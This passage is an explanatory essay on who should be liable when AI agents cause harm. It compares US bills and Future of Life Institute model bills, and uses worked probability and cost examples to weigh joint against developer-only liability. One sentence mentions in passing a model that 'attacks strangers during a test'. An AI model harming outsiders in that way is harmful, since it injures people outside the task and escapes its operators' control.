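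*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the draft CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan proposed in October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when their agents cause harm. According to The Independent, the RISE Act, a 2025 bill from Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, could instead protect developers from liability for errors if they disclosed how their systems work, while doctors, lawyers and other professionals who used those systems would remain liable for their own work.

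The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, has drafted model bills for both approaches. Its product liability bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on each one's contribution. Its strict liability bill would make the developers of frontier models alone liable for catastrophic harm, exempting deployers, integrators, tool providers and users. A victim would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. Both bills would void contracts that shift the developer's liability to others.

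### One payer or several

People have good reason to worry about spreading agency across a system, since a customer with burnt furniture can't afford to sue four companies that all blame each other. A rule that makes one company liable for everything is simple and cheap to apply. The developer may also be the only company with enough money to pay for a serious accident.

But relying on one company has its own danger. Suppose that each of the four companies in the charger case has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to pay. If only the developer is liable, the customer has a 5 per cent chance of getting nothing. If each company owes only its own share, the chance that at least one share goes unpaid is

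1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19,

or about one in five. If any of them can be made to pay the whole sum, she gets nothing only when all four fail:

0.05⁴ ≈ 0.000006,

or about one in 160,000. The true figure would be worse, because a faulty model that causes fires in a thousand homes could bankrupt several of them together. Joint liability would still protect her better than either alternative, as long as she can establish that more than one company is liable.

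Concentrated liability can also make the other companies less careful. Suppose the rental company's setup has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a 60,000-euro fire, an expected loss of 600 euros. It could remove most of that risk by having an employee approve electrical parts, for 200 euros a year. If the model developer pays for every fire, the rental company saves 200 euros by skipping the approval. The developer could respond by requiring approval for electrical parts or charging more to customers who turn it off. But here the developer sells its model to the agent maker and may never see the rental company's settings.

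The case for holding only the developer liable is therefore stronger when the developer also runs the harness and sets the permissions, or when its model attacks strangers during a test, and weaker when customers choose the tools and limits. Restricting strict liability to catastrophic harm, as the institute's bill does, avoids some of these problems, but even a large developer may be unable to pay for harm on that scale. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the limit of the policy.

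Joint liability also burdens careful companies. An agent maker with a tenth of the fault may have to pay the whole sum first and spend years recovering the rest. It might reasonably refuse to include tools from small suppliers, or raise its prices. This seems better than leaving the customer unpaid, because the agent maker can inspect its suppliers, require them to carry insurance, and keep logs that show what went wrong, none of which the customer could do before she plugged in the charger.

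The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let a court hold the deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the deployer could then seek repayment of the developer's share. That right may be worth little if the developer is insolvent, so the deployer would have good reason to check the developer's finances before connecting the agent to anything expensive.
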